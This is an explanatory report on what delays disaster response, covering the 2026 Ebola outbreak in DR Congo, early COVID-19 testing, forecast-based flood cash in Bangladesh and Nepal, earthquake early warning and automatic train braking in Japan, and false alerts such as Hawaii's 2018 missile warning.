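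The comparison with DR Congo is useful but unfair, because Uganda mostly had to find imported cases, was more secure, and had received informal notice of suspected cases in Ituri. Many of the people who reviewed Uganda's response had also worked on it. Still, Uganda had no vaccine or treatment for this virus either, so its result shows that older methods such as isolating patients and tracing their contacts can contain it when health workers find cases early.

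### After the declaration in DR Congo

DR Congo still lacked the means to stop the virus after identifying it. Akem and Oben report that by 27 May, 126 of the 774 samples collected were still untested. The laboratory in Ituri analysed only three of the 73 samples it received that day. Early assessments found no standard Ebola treatment centre in the province. On 21 May, after rumours had spread about the disease and the responders, people set fire to two treatment tents at a hospital while six patients were receiving care.

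By August some unpaid health workers were on strike, and teams were short of protective equipment. Between 60% and 70% of new cases were in people nobody was monitoring as contacts, so responders did not know about most chains of infection until someone fell ill.

The July figures below are from Zabré, the August figures are from WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and the December figures are from a later WHO update.

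| Date | Confirmed cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | 8 | 4 |
| 27 May | 125 | 17 |
| 1 July | 1,460 | 452 |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 |

The rise in May partly reflects laboratories catching up. In July and August the total doubled about every four weeks, and after that it took about three months to double again. Growth has slowed, but transmission was still active in 44 health districts on 2 December. Responders were following up 79 to 84% of known contacts each week, below their 95% target. WHO attributes the difficulties to insecurity, a lack of resources and transport, poor mobile coverage, people on the move, and fear.

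Cuts in foreign aid may have slowed both detection and response. *The cost of blind spots* argues that closing USAID, the American aid agency, in 2025 weakened the world's ability to detect outbreaks. That is plausible, but the effect of the cuts is hard to separate from that of the conflict. More money would also have helped in Bunia only if someone had spent it on a different test.

### Early COVID-19

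COVID-19 took less time to recognise than the 2026 Ebola outbreak, but many governments did little for weeks after learning of it. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its member states' request, reconstructed the first months in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2019 | Doctors in Wuhan, China, treat patients with an unexplained pneumonia |
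| 30–31 December | The city's health authority alerts hospitals, and WHO learns of the cluster |
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome |
| 20 January | Chinese officials confirm that it spreads between people |
| 22–23 January | WHO's emergency committee meets and cannot agree |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency, with 98 cases outside China |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with about 37,000 cases outside China |

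*100 days into the BDBV response* (2026), by CEPI, which funds vaccine development, puts the time from the first case to the first report to WHO at three months for the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–16, about one month for COVID-19, and under two weeks for the 2026 Ebola outbreak. The last figure does not take account of the outbreak's start in February.

The Panel judged that the outbreak had probably met the conditions for an international emergency by 22 January. On that view, the committee's disagreement caused eight days of authority delay. WHO used the word "pandemic" 41 days after the declaration. The Panel called February a lost month because many governments waited instead of testing, tracing contacts and preparing hospitals. WHO can declare an emergency but can't make a government act on it, and a machine that had issued the declaration on 22 January would have had the same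 problem.

Some governments that wanted to act could not tell where the virus was. On 4 February 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a test developed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Many state laboratories found that one component of the test gave unreliable results. Other laboratories had their own tests but needed the FDA's authorisation to use them. The CDC let laboratories leave out the faulty component on 26 February, and the FDA relaxed its authorisation requirement three days later.

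The faulty kits were a resource delay, and the FDA's rule added an authority delay. Together they caused a sensing delay of about three weeks, during which the virus spread through American cities largely undetected. South Korea had authorised a commercial test on the same day as the United States, and by the end of February it had tested tens of thousands of people. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, South Korean officials had changed the rules so that companies' tests could come into use quickly in an emergency.

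### What a week costs

Early in an epidemic, cases tend to double at regular intervals. The number of cases after a delay is roughly:

*cases after the delay = cases now × 2^(days of delay ÷ doubling time)*

*Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus* (McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues, 2026) assumes doubling times of 7, 10 and 14 days because the outbreak's growth rate in May was not known. The table starts with 100 cases and also includes a doubling time of 5 days, close to that of reported COVID-19 cases outside China between 30 January and 11 March 2020.

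| Doubling time | Cases after one week | Cases after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 264 | 1,838 |
| 7 days | 200 | 800 |
| 10 days | 162 | 429 |
| 14 days | 141 | 283 |

If cases doubled every 10 days, the outbreak in DR Congo would have grown by 87% in the nine days between the alert and laboratory detection. If they doubled every 5 days, cases would multiply by 18 during a three-week delay like the American one, but the delay would not account for all of that growth, because tests could not have stopped it entirely. These calculations also stop working once people change their behaviour or many of them are immune. McCabe and colleagues estimated that between 280 and 2,520 people in DR Congo had caught the virus by 27 May, when laboratories had confirmed 125 cases.

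### Detection within 24 hours

In October 2026, WHO (2026) set a goal that by 2030 every country should be able to detect and understand new health threats within 24 hours of their appearance. In the five-country study, detection alone took a median of six days. Whether 24 hours is realistic depends on what counts as appearance. A day after developing a fever, the first patient may still be at home with what feels like malaria, and no system can detect that. The goal is more realistic if the 24 hours start with the first cluster of unexplained deaths and the nearest laboratory has a test that can identify the cause.

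Suppose an outbreak starts with one case and doubles every 10 days. Officials detect it on day 70, and their response stops the growth 20 days later, when there are about 512 cases. If they had detected it on day 1 and taken the same 20 days to respond, there would have been about four. If they had detected it on day 70 but responded in 10 days, there would have been about 256. A day saved at either stage reduces the number of cases by the same proportion, but in this example, as in DR Congo, far more days can be saved before detection.

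Early detection also makes the response easier. Uganda had to follow 831 contacts for its 20 cases, or about 42 for each. At that rate, 500 cases would produce more than 20,000 contacts, and someone would have to check on each of them for 21 days.

All this assumes that the response to an outbreak works. *Mechanics of Pandemics* (2026) notes that measures which reduce transmission too little only slow the outbreak's growth. If each patient infects two others on average, the measures have to prevent more than half of those infections to make the outbreak shrink. When a country lacks the staff, security or public trust to do that, detecting the outbreak sooner gives it more time to prepare but does not stop the spread.

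The response to mpox, a viral disease known for decades, came late even though the threat had already been detected. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’* (Cullinan, 2026) reports on an Independent Panel study of mpox. By 2023 there were signs in DR Congo that cases were rising and that a new variant was spreading through sexual contact. But according to Els Torreele, who wrote the study, "nobody was really listening until August 2024", when WHO declared an emergency for the second time. After the first declaration, in 2022, wealthy countries had vaccinated people at risk, but DR Congo had no vaccine to give.

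## Can the decision be made before the disaster?

Signs of a disaster often appear well before anyone commits money to the response, as happened with mpox in DR Congo. Aid organisations usually assess the damage, then appeal for funds and wait for donors to approve them. In the 2019 Bangladesh floods, cash from the UN's emergency fund reached households about 100 days after the water peaked.

Anticipatory action means delivering aid after a forecast or early signal and before the worst of the disaster. Governments, aid agencies and donors agree in advance on what each agency will do, the money to pay for it, and the trigger for starting, such as a forecast river level. When the forecast reaches the trigger, the agencies start work without a new appeal or approval. The funding side is called forecast-based financing. The trigger works like the evacuation trigger points that officials draw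 around a town for wildfires, except that it also has a budget attached.

### How a Red Cross protocol works

The Red Cross and Red Crescent call such a plan an early action protocol. The Bangladesh Red Crescent Society has one for river floods, with money from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC). *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), the UN's plan for that year's floods, lists the society's steps:

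1. A monitoring team logs the flood forecasts twice a day.
2. The team announces a readiness trigger if a global forecasting system gives more than a 50% chance of a severe flood about ten days ahead. Staff brief volunteers, collect details of households and score each one on its housing, dependants and past flood damage.
3. The team announces an activation trigger if the national forecasting centre predicts that the river will pass a set level in five days. Staff then rank local areas by the expected damage and choose who will receive cash.
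4. The society gives the list to the post office, which pays the households. Volunteers help people move their livestock and belongings.

The Red Crescent needs the days between the readiness trigger and the activation trigger. The UN plan warned that the society could not deliver its cash if the activation trigger came without a readiness trigger.

People still have a role on the day. IFRC reports that a committee met at 10 a.m. on 9 July 2024 and agreed that the forecast satisfied the first trigger, but that the river forecast never reached the second trigger, so CHF 248,188 of the CHF 259,432 budget went unspent. IFRC (2025) counts 28,948 people assisted, presumably mostly with warnings, since the society spent so little.

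### Bangladesh, July 2020

In 2020 the UN used the same approach on a larger scale along the Jamuna, the main channel of the Brahmaputra in Bangladesh. It set aside $5.3 million from its Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF). The readiness trigger was a ten-day forecast of more than a 50% chance that the river's flow would exceed 100,000 cubic metres per second for three days, which happens about once in five years. The activation trigger was a five-day forecast that the water at Bahadurabad, a gauging station, would rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level.

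| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | The UN's emergency relief coordinator approves the plan and its funding |
| 4 July | Forecast meets the readiness trigger, and CERF releases $5.2 million |
| 11 July | Forecast meets the activation trigger |
| 14 July | River passes the trigger level, and more than half of the households receive their cash |
| 16 July | River peaks at Bahadurabad |
| 22 July | Most common date for flooding to peak in the villages |
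| 30 July | Last households receive their cash |

The readiness trigger for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh was met on a Saturday afternoon, and within four hours the agencies had authority to spend. *UN helps monsoon-affected river communities in Bangladesh before peak flooding hits*, from OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, calls this the fastest allocation in the history of the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF). The agencies spent their own money first because a bank transfer from CERF would have arrived too late.

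A computer that released the money instantly could have saved at most those four hours. The first payments went out ten days after the readiness trigger. The agencies spent the first seven days preparing and waiting for the more precise forecast. The World Food Programme (WFP), which handled most of the cash, then took three days to pay.

WFP planned to pay 55,500 households but targeted 40,000, reached 38,000 by phone and paid 23,434. It had contracted only one mobile payment company, bKash, and could not pay anyone whose bKash account was inactive or whose number was wrong. Gettliffe, in *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*, also blames slow subcontracting, pandemic restrictions and too little time to check the lists. Counting people who received farm supplies and hygiene kits from other agencies, the pilot directly reached 321,715 of a planned 390,000 people, according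 to Seppo (2021) in *Bangladesh Rapid Response*.

### Did the cash help?

Each household received 4,500 taka ($53), enough for about two weeks of food. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,803 households on WFP's list that qualified for the cash with 2,235 that missed out because they had no working bKash account. Interviewers phoned both groups 10 to 12 weeks after the payments.

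| Outcome | Without cash | With cash |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| An adult went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | 11% |

The last result is the most striking, but it comes from a smaller survey done five months after the flood and relies on people's memories. By then, the two groups no longer differed in children's meals or life satisfaction, though adults in households that received cash were eating better.

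The study was not a randomised trial. People who keep a payment account working may also be better at coping with a flood, and the households that received cash had slightly more schooling. Among people with no schooling, the main welfare results held up, but the effects on preparation and lost assets were no longer statistically significant. The cash may also have worked partly as a warning, since only 60% of the households that didn't receive cash said they had received a warning.

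Pople and colleagues could not tell whether cash before a flood does more good than the same cash afterwards. In *Fast Action for Floods* (2025), Christian, Dunsch and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to early or late payment. Everyone received the same warnings and, within each country, the same amount. The late groups were paid a month to a month and a half after the flood peaked.

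Before the late groups were paid, the early groups scored 2.4% higher on a measure of diet and 6.8% lower on a measure of coping methods such as skipping meals. They also reported less depression and anxiety and more satisfaction with their lives. Once the late groups were paid, the differences mostly disappeared. The early groups therefore lived better for some weeks and were no worse off later.

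In Nepal, the anticipatory cash started to arrive two days after the flood peaked, and it still helped. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from having money during the hardest weeks rather than from preparing before the water arrives. If so, a fast payment after the flood might do nearly as well and would not depend on a forecast. But the Nepalese payment was almost three times as large as the one in Bangladesh, so the two countries are hard to compare.

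*Anticipatory cash transfers for climate resilience* reports a randomised trial with 1,450 households in north-east Nigeria. Households paid before the flood took more protective measures than those paid afterwards, but did not spend significantly more on food and other goods in the short term. All three studies measured hardship and preparation rather than deaths, so they can't show whether early cash saves lives.

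### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold causes false alarms, and a high one misses disasters. The standard way to balance them is to compare the cost of acting, *C*, with the loss that acting would prevent if the disaster came, *L*. If the forecast probability is *p*, waiting costs *p × L* on average, while acting costs *C* whatever happens. Acting therefore pays when:

*p > C ÷ L*

Suppose that helping a household costs $50 and prevents $200 of losses if there is a flood. Acting then saves money on average when the chance of a flood is above 25%. Over many years, forecasters give a 10% chance of a flood 40 times, a 30% chance 20 times and a 60% chance 10 times. If their forecasts are reliable, floods follow 4, 6 and 6 of these forecasts, respectively.

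| Rule | Times paid | False alarms | Missed floods | Total cost per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 0 | 0 | 16 | $3,200 |
| Pay at 60% | 10 | 4 | 10 | $2,500 |
| Pay at 30% or more | 30 | 18 | 4 | $2,300 |
| Always pay | 70 | 54 | 0 | $3,500 |

The total cost includes the payments and the preventable losses from missed floods. Paying at 30% or more is cheapest, even though 18 of the 30 payments are false alarms, because each false alarm wastes $50 while each missed flood costs $150 more than paying would have.

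When the aid is cash, the $50 is not entirely wasted because, as Pople and colleagues point out, it still goes to a poor household if the flood never comes. This lowers the real cost of a false alarm and justifies a lower threshold for acting.

A limited budget justifies requiring a higher probability of flooding before paying. The UN plan guaranteed only one payout, so a false alarm could have left nothing for a later flood. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a second flood that season, and a forecast would predict it. Keeping the money is then worth 0.4 × ($200 benefit − $50 cost), or $60, so paying now makes sense only if the chance of the first flood exceeds ($50 + $60) ÷ $200, or 55%.

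This problem arose in 2020, when the river passed the trigger level on 29 June but stayed above it for only 39 hours. The UN's rule required a forecast that it would stay above that level for three days. The Red Crescent had acted on its own protocol by the next day, according to IFRC's *Early action to save lives in Bangladesh amid severe flood forecast* (2020). If the UN had paid then too, it would have used its only guaranteed payout two weeks before a higher flood.

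The designers of the Bangladesh trigger based it on when houses flooded and on river records, rather than on costs and losses. Hassan (2021), in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, explains that residents had to leave when the river rose about one metre above the danger level, because water then covered their floors. The river reached that height about once in ten years. The five-day forecast was typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres, so the designers lowered the threshold to 0.85 metres above the danger level.

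Hassan also tested the readiness trigger against records since 1987. The trigger was met five times, and the river went on to pass the activation level in two of those cases, in 1988 and 2019. The river also passed that level three times with no readiness trigger beforehand. Eight events are too few for a reliable error rate, but missing three of five floods is a serious weakness if agencies need the extra days to prepare. *Bangladesh* (2021), a summary of the revised Red Crescent protocol, predicts that a newer version of the global forecast will do better, with 60% of readiness triggers leading to activation.

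The cost-loss rule suggests that the readiness threshold of 50% was too high. If preparing costs $5 per household and allows a saving of $150, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above about 3%. The true figures are unknown, but preparing costs much less than paying, so agencies can accept many more false alarms at that stage.

Thresholds also go out of date. Floods passed the trigger level in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020, perhaps because of climate change or silt in the river. A rule meant for exceptional floods could trigger payments almost every year unless someone keeps revising it.

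### When the rule fails

The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid out too late. In 2017 the Bank sold $320 million of these bonds to investors, who earned high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. The money would then go to poor countries. The conditions included a 12-week wait, continued growth in cases and a minimum number of deaths in more than one country. COVID-19 met them on 31 March 2020, two months after WHO declared an international emergency. The bonds and related contracts then paid out about $196 million.

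An Ebola outbreak in DR Congo from 2018 to 2020 killed more than 2,200 people but never triggered a payout from the World Bank's pandemic bonds, because too few people died in a second country. The strict conditions protected investors from paying for small outbreaks. But as officials wait for proof, a disaster becomes more likely and they can prevent less of the loss. Much of it has already happened by the time deaths pass a threshold in several countries.

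Other plans failed because the disaster struck somewhere they didn't cover. The charity GiveDirectly had enrolled villages in Mozambique to receive payments before floods. When Cyclone Freddy approached, the charity's staff could tell that the worst flooding would be far to the north, but they had enrolled nobody there and could not move the money. In October 2025, CERF released $4 million each for Haiti and Cuba before Hurricane Melissa arrived, and it released Cuba's money within four minutes of the trigger. Jamaica, where Melissa was the strongest storm ever recorded, had no such plan. CERF sent $4 million there only after landfall, though several days sooner than it otherwise could have (CERF, 2025).

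Two rules can also lead to different decisions in the same season. In July 2024, the Red Crescent's second trigger was never met, although WFP had already paid households in Bangladesh under the UN's plan. Christian and colleagues describe that flood as severe, with water above the UN's trigger level for two weeks. The two plans may have covered different places, but the Red Crescent has since begun to revise its protocol.

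In Nepal, the trigger worked but the cash arrived late. WFP says the trigger came three days before severe flooding in October 2022, while Christian and colleagues put it only one day before the peak. Fewer than half of the group meant to be paid early had their cash three days after the peak, though over 90% had it within two weeks. More lead time would help with such delays. Hassan notes that the 2020 flood in Bangladesh took more than two days to travel down the Jamuna, so agencies could start upstream and use that time to prepare payments farther down.

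### How much money works this way

Anticipatory action has grown quickly since 2022, according to two annual reviews by the Anticipation Hub, a network of organisations in the field. The figures come from the Hub's *Anticipatory action in 2024*, the announcement of that review, and *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026).

| Year | Times plans were activated | Money released |
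|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 47 | $53.8 million |
| 2023 | 98 | $198 million |
| 2024 | 121 | $110.7 million |
| 2025 | 146 | Almost $120 million |

The 2025 total comes to about $12.50 for each of the 9.6 million people reached. The number of plans in force rose from 154 to 262 that year.

CERF provided about half of the world's pre-arranged funding in 2024. By November 2025 it had committed $124.7 million to plans in 20 countries and had paid out $147 million since 2020. Over the same period its yearly income fell from $624 million to a projected $410 million, the lowest in a decade. The fund has to keep enough cash for several triggers in one season while still paying for emergencies that nobody planned for.

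### What people hand over to the rule

In anticipatory action, people still make the decision, but they make it in calm conditions. They choose the river, the water level, the kinds of household, the actions and the budget. The forecast determines only whether and when the plan starts. The agencies set up the 2020 plan in about two months, which was possible because the Red Crescent and WFP had been developing similar plans in Bangladesh since 2015.

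This kind of delegation is much narrower than letting an AI system judge a new situation and choose its own response. In Bangladesh, a wrong forecast could have cost CERF at most the $5.3 million it had set aside, and much of that would still have gone to poor families. CERF also usually limits its first commitment to two years, after which people have to decide whether to renew it.

People sometimes depart from the rule. In December 2020, tropical storm Chalane was heading for Mozambique with forecast winds slightly below the trigger. According to Anticipation Hub's *The aftermath of anticipatory humanitarian actions taken for severe tropical storm ‘Chalane’*, the Red Cross and government officials consulted forecasters and decided to act anyway. IFRC reports that before Cyclone Jude in 2025, the Mozambique Red Cross decided on 7 March to act but confirmed the decision only the next day,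 after the weather service announced that winds had reached 100 kilometres an hour. Landfall was due within about two days. Leaving room for judgment lets people correct a badly set threshold, but it can also bring back the wait for approval that the rule was meant to remove.

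## Which emergencies leave no time for a human decision?

The flood triggers in Bangladesh gave people days to check a forecast before the water came. An earthquake can leave only seconds between the first signal and the damage, less time than an official needs to read a message. This makes earthquakes the strongest case for letting machines act without human approval, as Japan's railways have done for decades.

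### How earthquake early warning works

An earthquake sends two main kinds of wave through the ground. P-waves travel at about 6 kilometres a second and usually do little damage. S-waves travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second and do much more. When P-waves reach the nearest seismographs, a computer estimates where the earthquake is, how large it is and which places will shake. It then sends an alert, which travels far faster than the S-waves.

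*warning time = (distance from source ÷ S-wave speed) − (time for P-waves to reach a station + processing and delivery time)*

If the nearest station is 20 kilometres from an earthquake's source, the P-waves take 3.3 seconds to reach it. If processing and delivering the alert take another 5 seconds, the alert arrives 8.3 seconds after the earthquake starts.

| Distance from source | S-waves arrive after | Warning from an automatic alert | Warning if someone takes 30 seconds to approve it |
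|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 2.9 seconds | None | None |
| 30 km | 8.6 seconds | 0.2 seconds | None |
| 50 km | 14.3 seconds | 6 seconds | None |
| 100 km | 28.6 seconds | 20 seconds | None |
| 200 km | 57.1 seconds | 49 seconds | 19 seconds |

Within 29 kilometres of an earthquake's source, the S-waves arrive before the alert. Shaking is usually worst in this blind zone. Faster computers can shrink the zone, but even with instant processing it would extend 12 kilometres. The State of California's *Get Alerts* tells residents that the alert may arrive during the shaking or after it has passed.

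A thirty-second approval would be quick, about as fast as many of the decisions that Klein and colleagues recorded among fire officers, but it would still widen the blind zone to 134 kilometres. Many destructive earthquakes do most of their damage within that distance.

### What runs without anyone's approval

Central Japan Railway Company installed an earthquake alarm system on its Tokyo–Osaka high-speed line in 1992. According to Nipponia, a Japanese magazine, the system took three seconds after detecting P-waves to send a signal to stop the trains. A 2004 version cut this to two seconds and caused fewer needless stops for small jolts.

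The magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan on 11 March 2011 was the hardest test of automatic braking. A seismograph on the coast measured S-waves above a set level and cut the power to about 170 kilometres of track, according to the Government of Japan (2013). Two trains were running there at about 270 km/h. Their emergency brakes came on about three seconds later, some ten seconds before the tremors arrived. The operator, JR East, reports that no high-speed train in service derailed. A test train derailed while entering Sendai station at about 72 km/h, and its driver felt the shaking and saw the stop signal at the same moment, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board (2013).

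The record is good, but the brakes are only part of the reason. If they slowed the trains by roughly 3 km/h each second, the two trains were still travelling at about 240 km/h when the tremors reached them. Strong viaducts probably helped too. In 2004 a high-speed train derailed during an earthquake in Niigata, though nobody died. It was so close to the earthquake's source that an alarm could give almost no warning.

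JR East later shortened the average time between detection and braking from 3.9 seconds to 1.3, according to Nordot, a Japanese news service. A train at 320 km/h covers about 230 metres in the 2.6 seconds saved, so its stopping distance is shorter by that much.

Many Japanese lifts also stop at the nearest floor and open their doors when a sensor detects P-waves. Household gas meters prevent fires without advance warning by cutting the supply when they sense strong shaking. Residents can restore the gas themselves by pressing a button and waiting a few minutes. Phone alerts also go out automatically, but people still have to drop and take cover.

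### How accurate the alerts are

Japan's public earthquake alerts, which began in 2007, go to phones, televisions and loudspeakers. During the 2011 earthquake, the first forecast went to specialised users 5.4 seconds after a station first recorded it, according to Yamasaki. But the fault was still breaking, so the early waves did not show how large the earthquake would become. The system never estimated a magnitude above 8.1, and it sent no public warning to Tokyo, where the shaking was strong.

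Early estimates can also be far too high. On 24 August 2026, a laboratory in Chengdu, China, sent an alert for a magnitude 7.7 earthquake five seconds after the ground began to move. Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) reports that the estimate fell to 6.4 a second later and to 3.7 a second after that. The official magnitude was 4.7. Waiting two more seconds would have prevented the error but would have widened the blind zone by 7 kilometres.

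Japan had a much larger false alarm on 16 October 2026. At 12:40 p.m. its weather agency warned northern and central Japan of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake, which would have been the largest ever recorded. The alert sounded on millions of phones, according to CNA's *Japan retracts mistaken magnitude 9.9 quake alert* (2026). The real earthquake was a magnitude 6.9 off Kamchatka in Russia. Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026) reports that the strongest shaking in Japan was 1 on the national intensity scale, which goes up to 7. The agency cancelled the warning after eight minutes. Trains on part of the Tokyo–Osaka line stopped automatically and restarted at about 1 p.m., according to FNN's *「びっくりした」緊急地震速報取り消しで各地混乱* (2026).

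The agency found two faults and had repaired them by 17 November, according to News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert*. A programming defect let the system use one location to calculate the magnitude and another to predict the shaking. A mistake during an update also stopped the system from excluding very distant earthquakes from the magnitude calculation. Human error in the software could therefore still affect the decision after it was automated.

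ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system run by the US Geological Survey (USGS), covers California, Oregon and Washington. On 4 December 2025 it sent an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (USGS, 2026) traces the error to five stations. Three produced false readings because of faulty communications, one had a broken seismometer, and one picked up city noise. ShakeAlert's operations lead told KQED that it was the first completely false alert the system had delivered, though it had previously alerted too many people about real earthquakes. FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* reports that the cancellation took about an hour.

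Some alerts that seem like false alarms are sent deliberately. When a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck Mendocino County, California, in June 2026, people as far away as Oakland received alerts but felt almost nothing. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026), they were alerted because the system sends alerts wherever it predicts even weak shaking.

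### Google's phone network

Google uses the motion sensors in Android phones as a network of crude seismographs. If many phones in an area shake at once, its servers estimate the earthquake's size and alert other phones. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Allen, 2025) describes more than 1,200 alerts across 98 countries. The network increased the number of people with access to earthquake warnings about tenfold, to 2.5 billion. Venezuela, where earthquakes killed people in June 2026, has no warning system of its own (Boone and Rodriguez, 2026, *What to know about earthquake early warning systems*).

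The network failed in its most important test. On 6 February 2023 a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Turkey at 4:17 a.m., and a second large one followed that day. Together they killed at least 55,000 people. Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes* reports that Google's system estimated the first at magnitude 4.5 after seven seconds and never raised its estimate above 4.9. The system therefore sent half a million phones a mild alert. Only 469 phones received the loud version, which overrides "Do not disturb", according to bne IntelliNews' *Google early warning app in 2023 failed to notify 10mn* (2025). Ten million people could have received it, with up to 35 seconds to act.

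When Google later simulated the first earthquake, the system this time sent the loud alert to 10 million people, according to 9to5Google. This is weak evidence, because the engineers already knew what had happened. It is also unclear how many lives a correct alert would have saved. People closest to the fault would have had the least time, and taking cover does little good if the whole building collapses.

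The system did much better when a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck near Istanbul in April 2025. Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* that it detected the earthquake in 5.3 seconds and alerted more than 16 million people. The median warning was 56 seconds, but this was for weak shaking, so many of those people were in little danger. The study comes from Google's own research group. A magnitude 6.2 is also easier to estimate than a 7.8 because the fault finishes breaking much sooner.

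### What makes an automatic action safe

Automatic braking responds to one clear signal, such as ground motion above a set level. The system can only stop the trains, an action engineers approved in advance. A mistake usually just delays passengers, and staff can restart the trains within minutes.

A phone alert about an earthquake is even easier to reverse, because it soon expires. People who take cover and feel no shaking know within a minute or two that they can get up, even if no correction arrives.

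The harm from an error also depends on how far it spreads. A fault in shared software can stop every train in a region, while a driver who brakes by mistake stops only one. Japan's October alert did little harm by disaster standards, but the same fault in a system that ordered evacuations would have been far more dangerous.

Few other disaster decisions meet all these conditions. The judgments below are rough.

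| Decision | Signal | Cost of a mistake | Reversal | Suitable for automation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a road that floods | Water reaches a sensor | A detour | Minutes | Yes |
| Repeat a national flash flood warning on local phones | The warning itself | Lost sleep and some trust | A second message | Yes |
| Sound tsunami sirens near the source | Large undersea earthquake | Some injuries or deaths as people flee | Possible, but people are already moving | Yes, because waiting is worse |
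| Cut power lines in high wind | Wind speed | No power for medical equipment, pumps or phones | Hours, while crews inspect the lines | Only with safeguards for those who depend on power |
| Evacuate a city before a hurricane | An uncertain forecast | Millions of dollars, and deaths on the road | A day or more | No |

Deciding whether to sound a tsunami siren is the hardest of these cases, because a false alarm can kill people, as happened in March 2005, but waiting for proof of a wave can use up all the time people have to escape. City evacuations are easier because officials have days to decide.

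### Hawaii's false missile alert

On 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a false alert on their phones, televisions and radios that a ballistic missile was coming and they should take shelter immediately. A person sent the alert, so the incident is weak evidence of how often machines make mistakes, but it shows how long a correction can take when nobody has prepared for one. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, gave the timeline to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and mobile networks.

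| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 a.m. | A supervisor starts an unannounced drill |
| 8:07 | An officer sends a real alert |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | Staff stop the alert from being sent again |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on social media |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss sending a correction to phones and broadcasters |
| 8:30 | They call FEMA |
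| 8:31 | An official starts to write the correction |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out |

The drill recording included the words "this is not a drill" as well as "exercise, exercise, exercise". The officer reported hearing only "this is not a drill", though the FCC could not interview him to check. Tests and real alerts used the same software screen and confirmation question, and no second person had to approve the message.

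The agency knew within two minutes that the alert was false, but took another 36 to correct it on the channels it had used to send it. Cancelling the alert at 8:12 stopped further transmissions but did not remove the message from phones or tell people they were safe. Staff then spent about 15 minutes contacting county agencies and broadcasters while calls from the public jammed their phone lines. The governor could not repost the correction until 8:24 because he did not know his Twitter password.

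The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had no procedure for a false alert and no correction ready to send. Its staff also sought help from FEMA, although a federal inspector general later found that they did not need its approval, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Everyone agreed on the type of message within 45 seconds, but writing and sending the correction took 14 minutes. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay.

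Much of the delay was reaction time, since someone who thought much faster could have sent a correction by 8:10. An AI system could have written the message in seconds, but so could someone using a saved template, like the one Hawaii has since created.

The state now also requires two officers to approve every alert. RAND's *Deadly Delay* (2018) cites estimates that a missile from North Korea would take 20 to 30 minutes to reach Hawaii, and that the first five might pass before the state heard about it. A second officer who took one minute would use at most a fifteenth of the remaining time. In the earthquake example, a one-minute delay would widen the blind zone from 29 kilometres to about 240.

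## How strong is the evidence that coordination causes most of the delay?

Hawaii's emergency agency was slow to correct its false missile alert largely because it had no correction ready. Reviews of disasters more often blame poor coordination, so readers could easily conclude that it causes most of the delay in disaster response.

Most of the evidence comes from public inquiries and after-action reports, which agencies write or commission after an emergency. The best ones reconstruct a single event in great detail, but they are much less reliable as a guide to what usually causes delay.

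### Studies that compare many reports

The best-known study, *Lessons We Don't Learn* (Donahue and Tuohy, 2006), draws on reports on large emergencies from the previous two decades and a day spent questioning eleven senior incident managers. When asked what goes wrong every time, several managers immediately named confused and competing command structures, and the rest agreed. The study also lists the topics that came up in reports on eight emergencies, including Hurricane Katrina and the Columbine shooting. But the list counts a report that praised an agency's leadership the same as one that criticised it, and the study used no formal coding scheme.

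*Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning* (Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger, 2012) was more systematic. Two reviewers independently coded 91 American reports on the 2009–10 flu pandemic and on Hurricanes Katrina, Gustav and Ike. Of 179 statements about problems in running emergency operations, 23% concerned confusion over roles and 17% concerned poor use of the standard command system. The reviewers looked only at public warnings, information sharing and coordination, so they could not tell whether shortages caused more trouble than poor coordination. Some shortages still appeared in the results, including a lack of staff, which accounted for 31% of the problems with telephone helplines.

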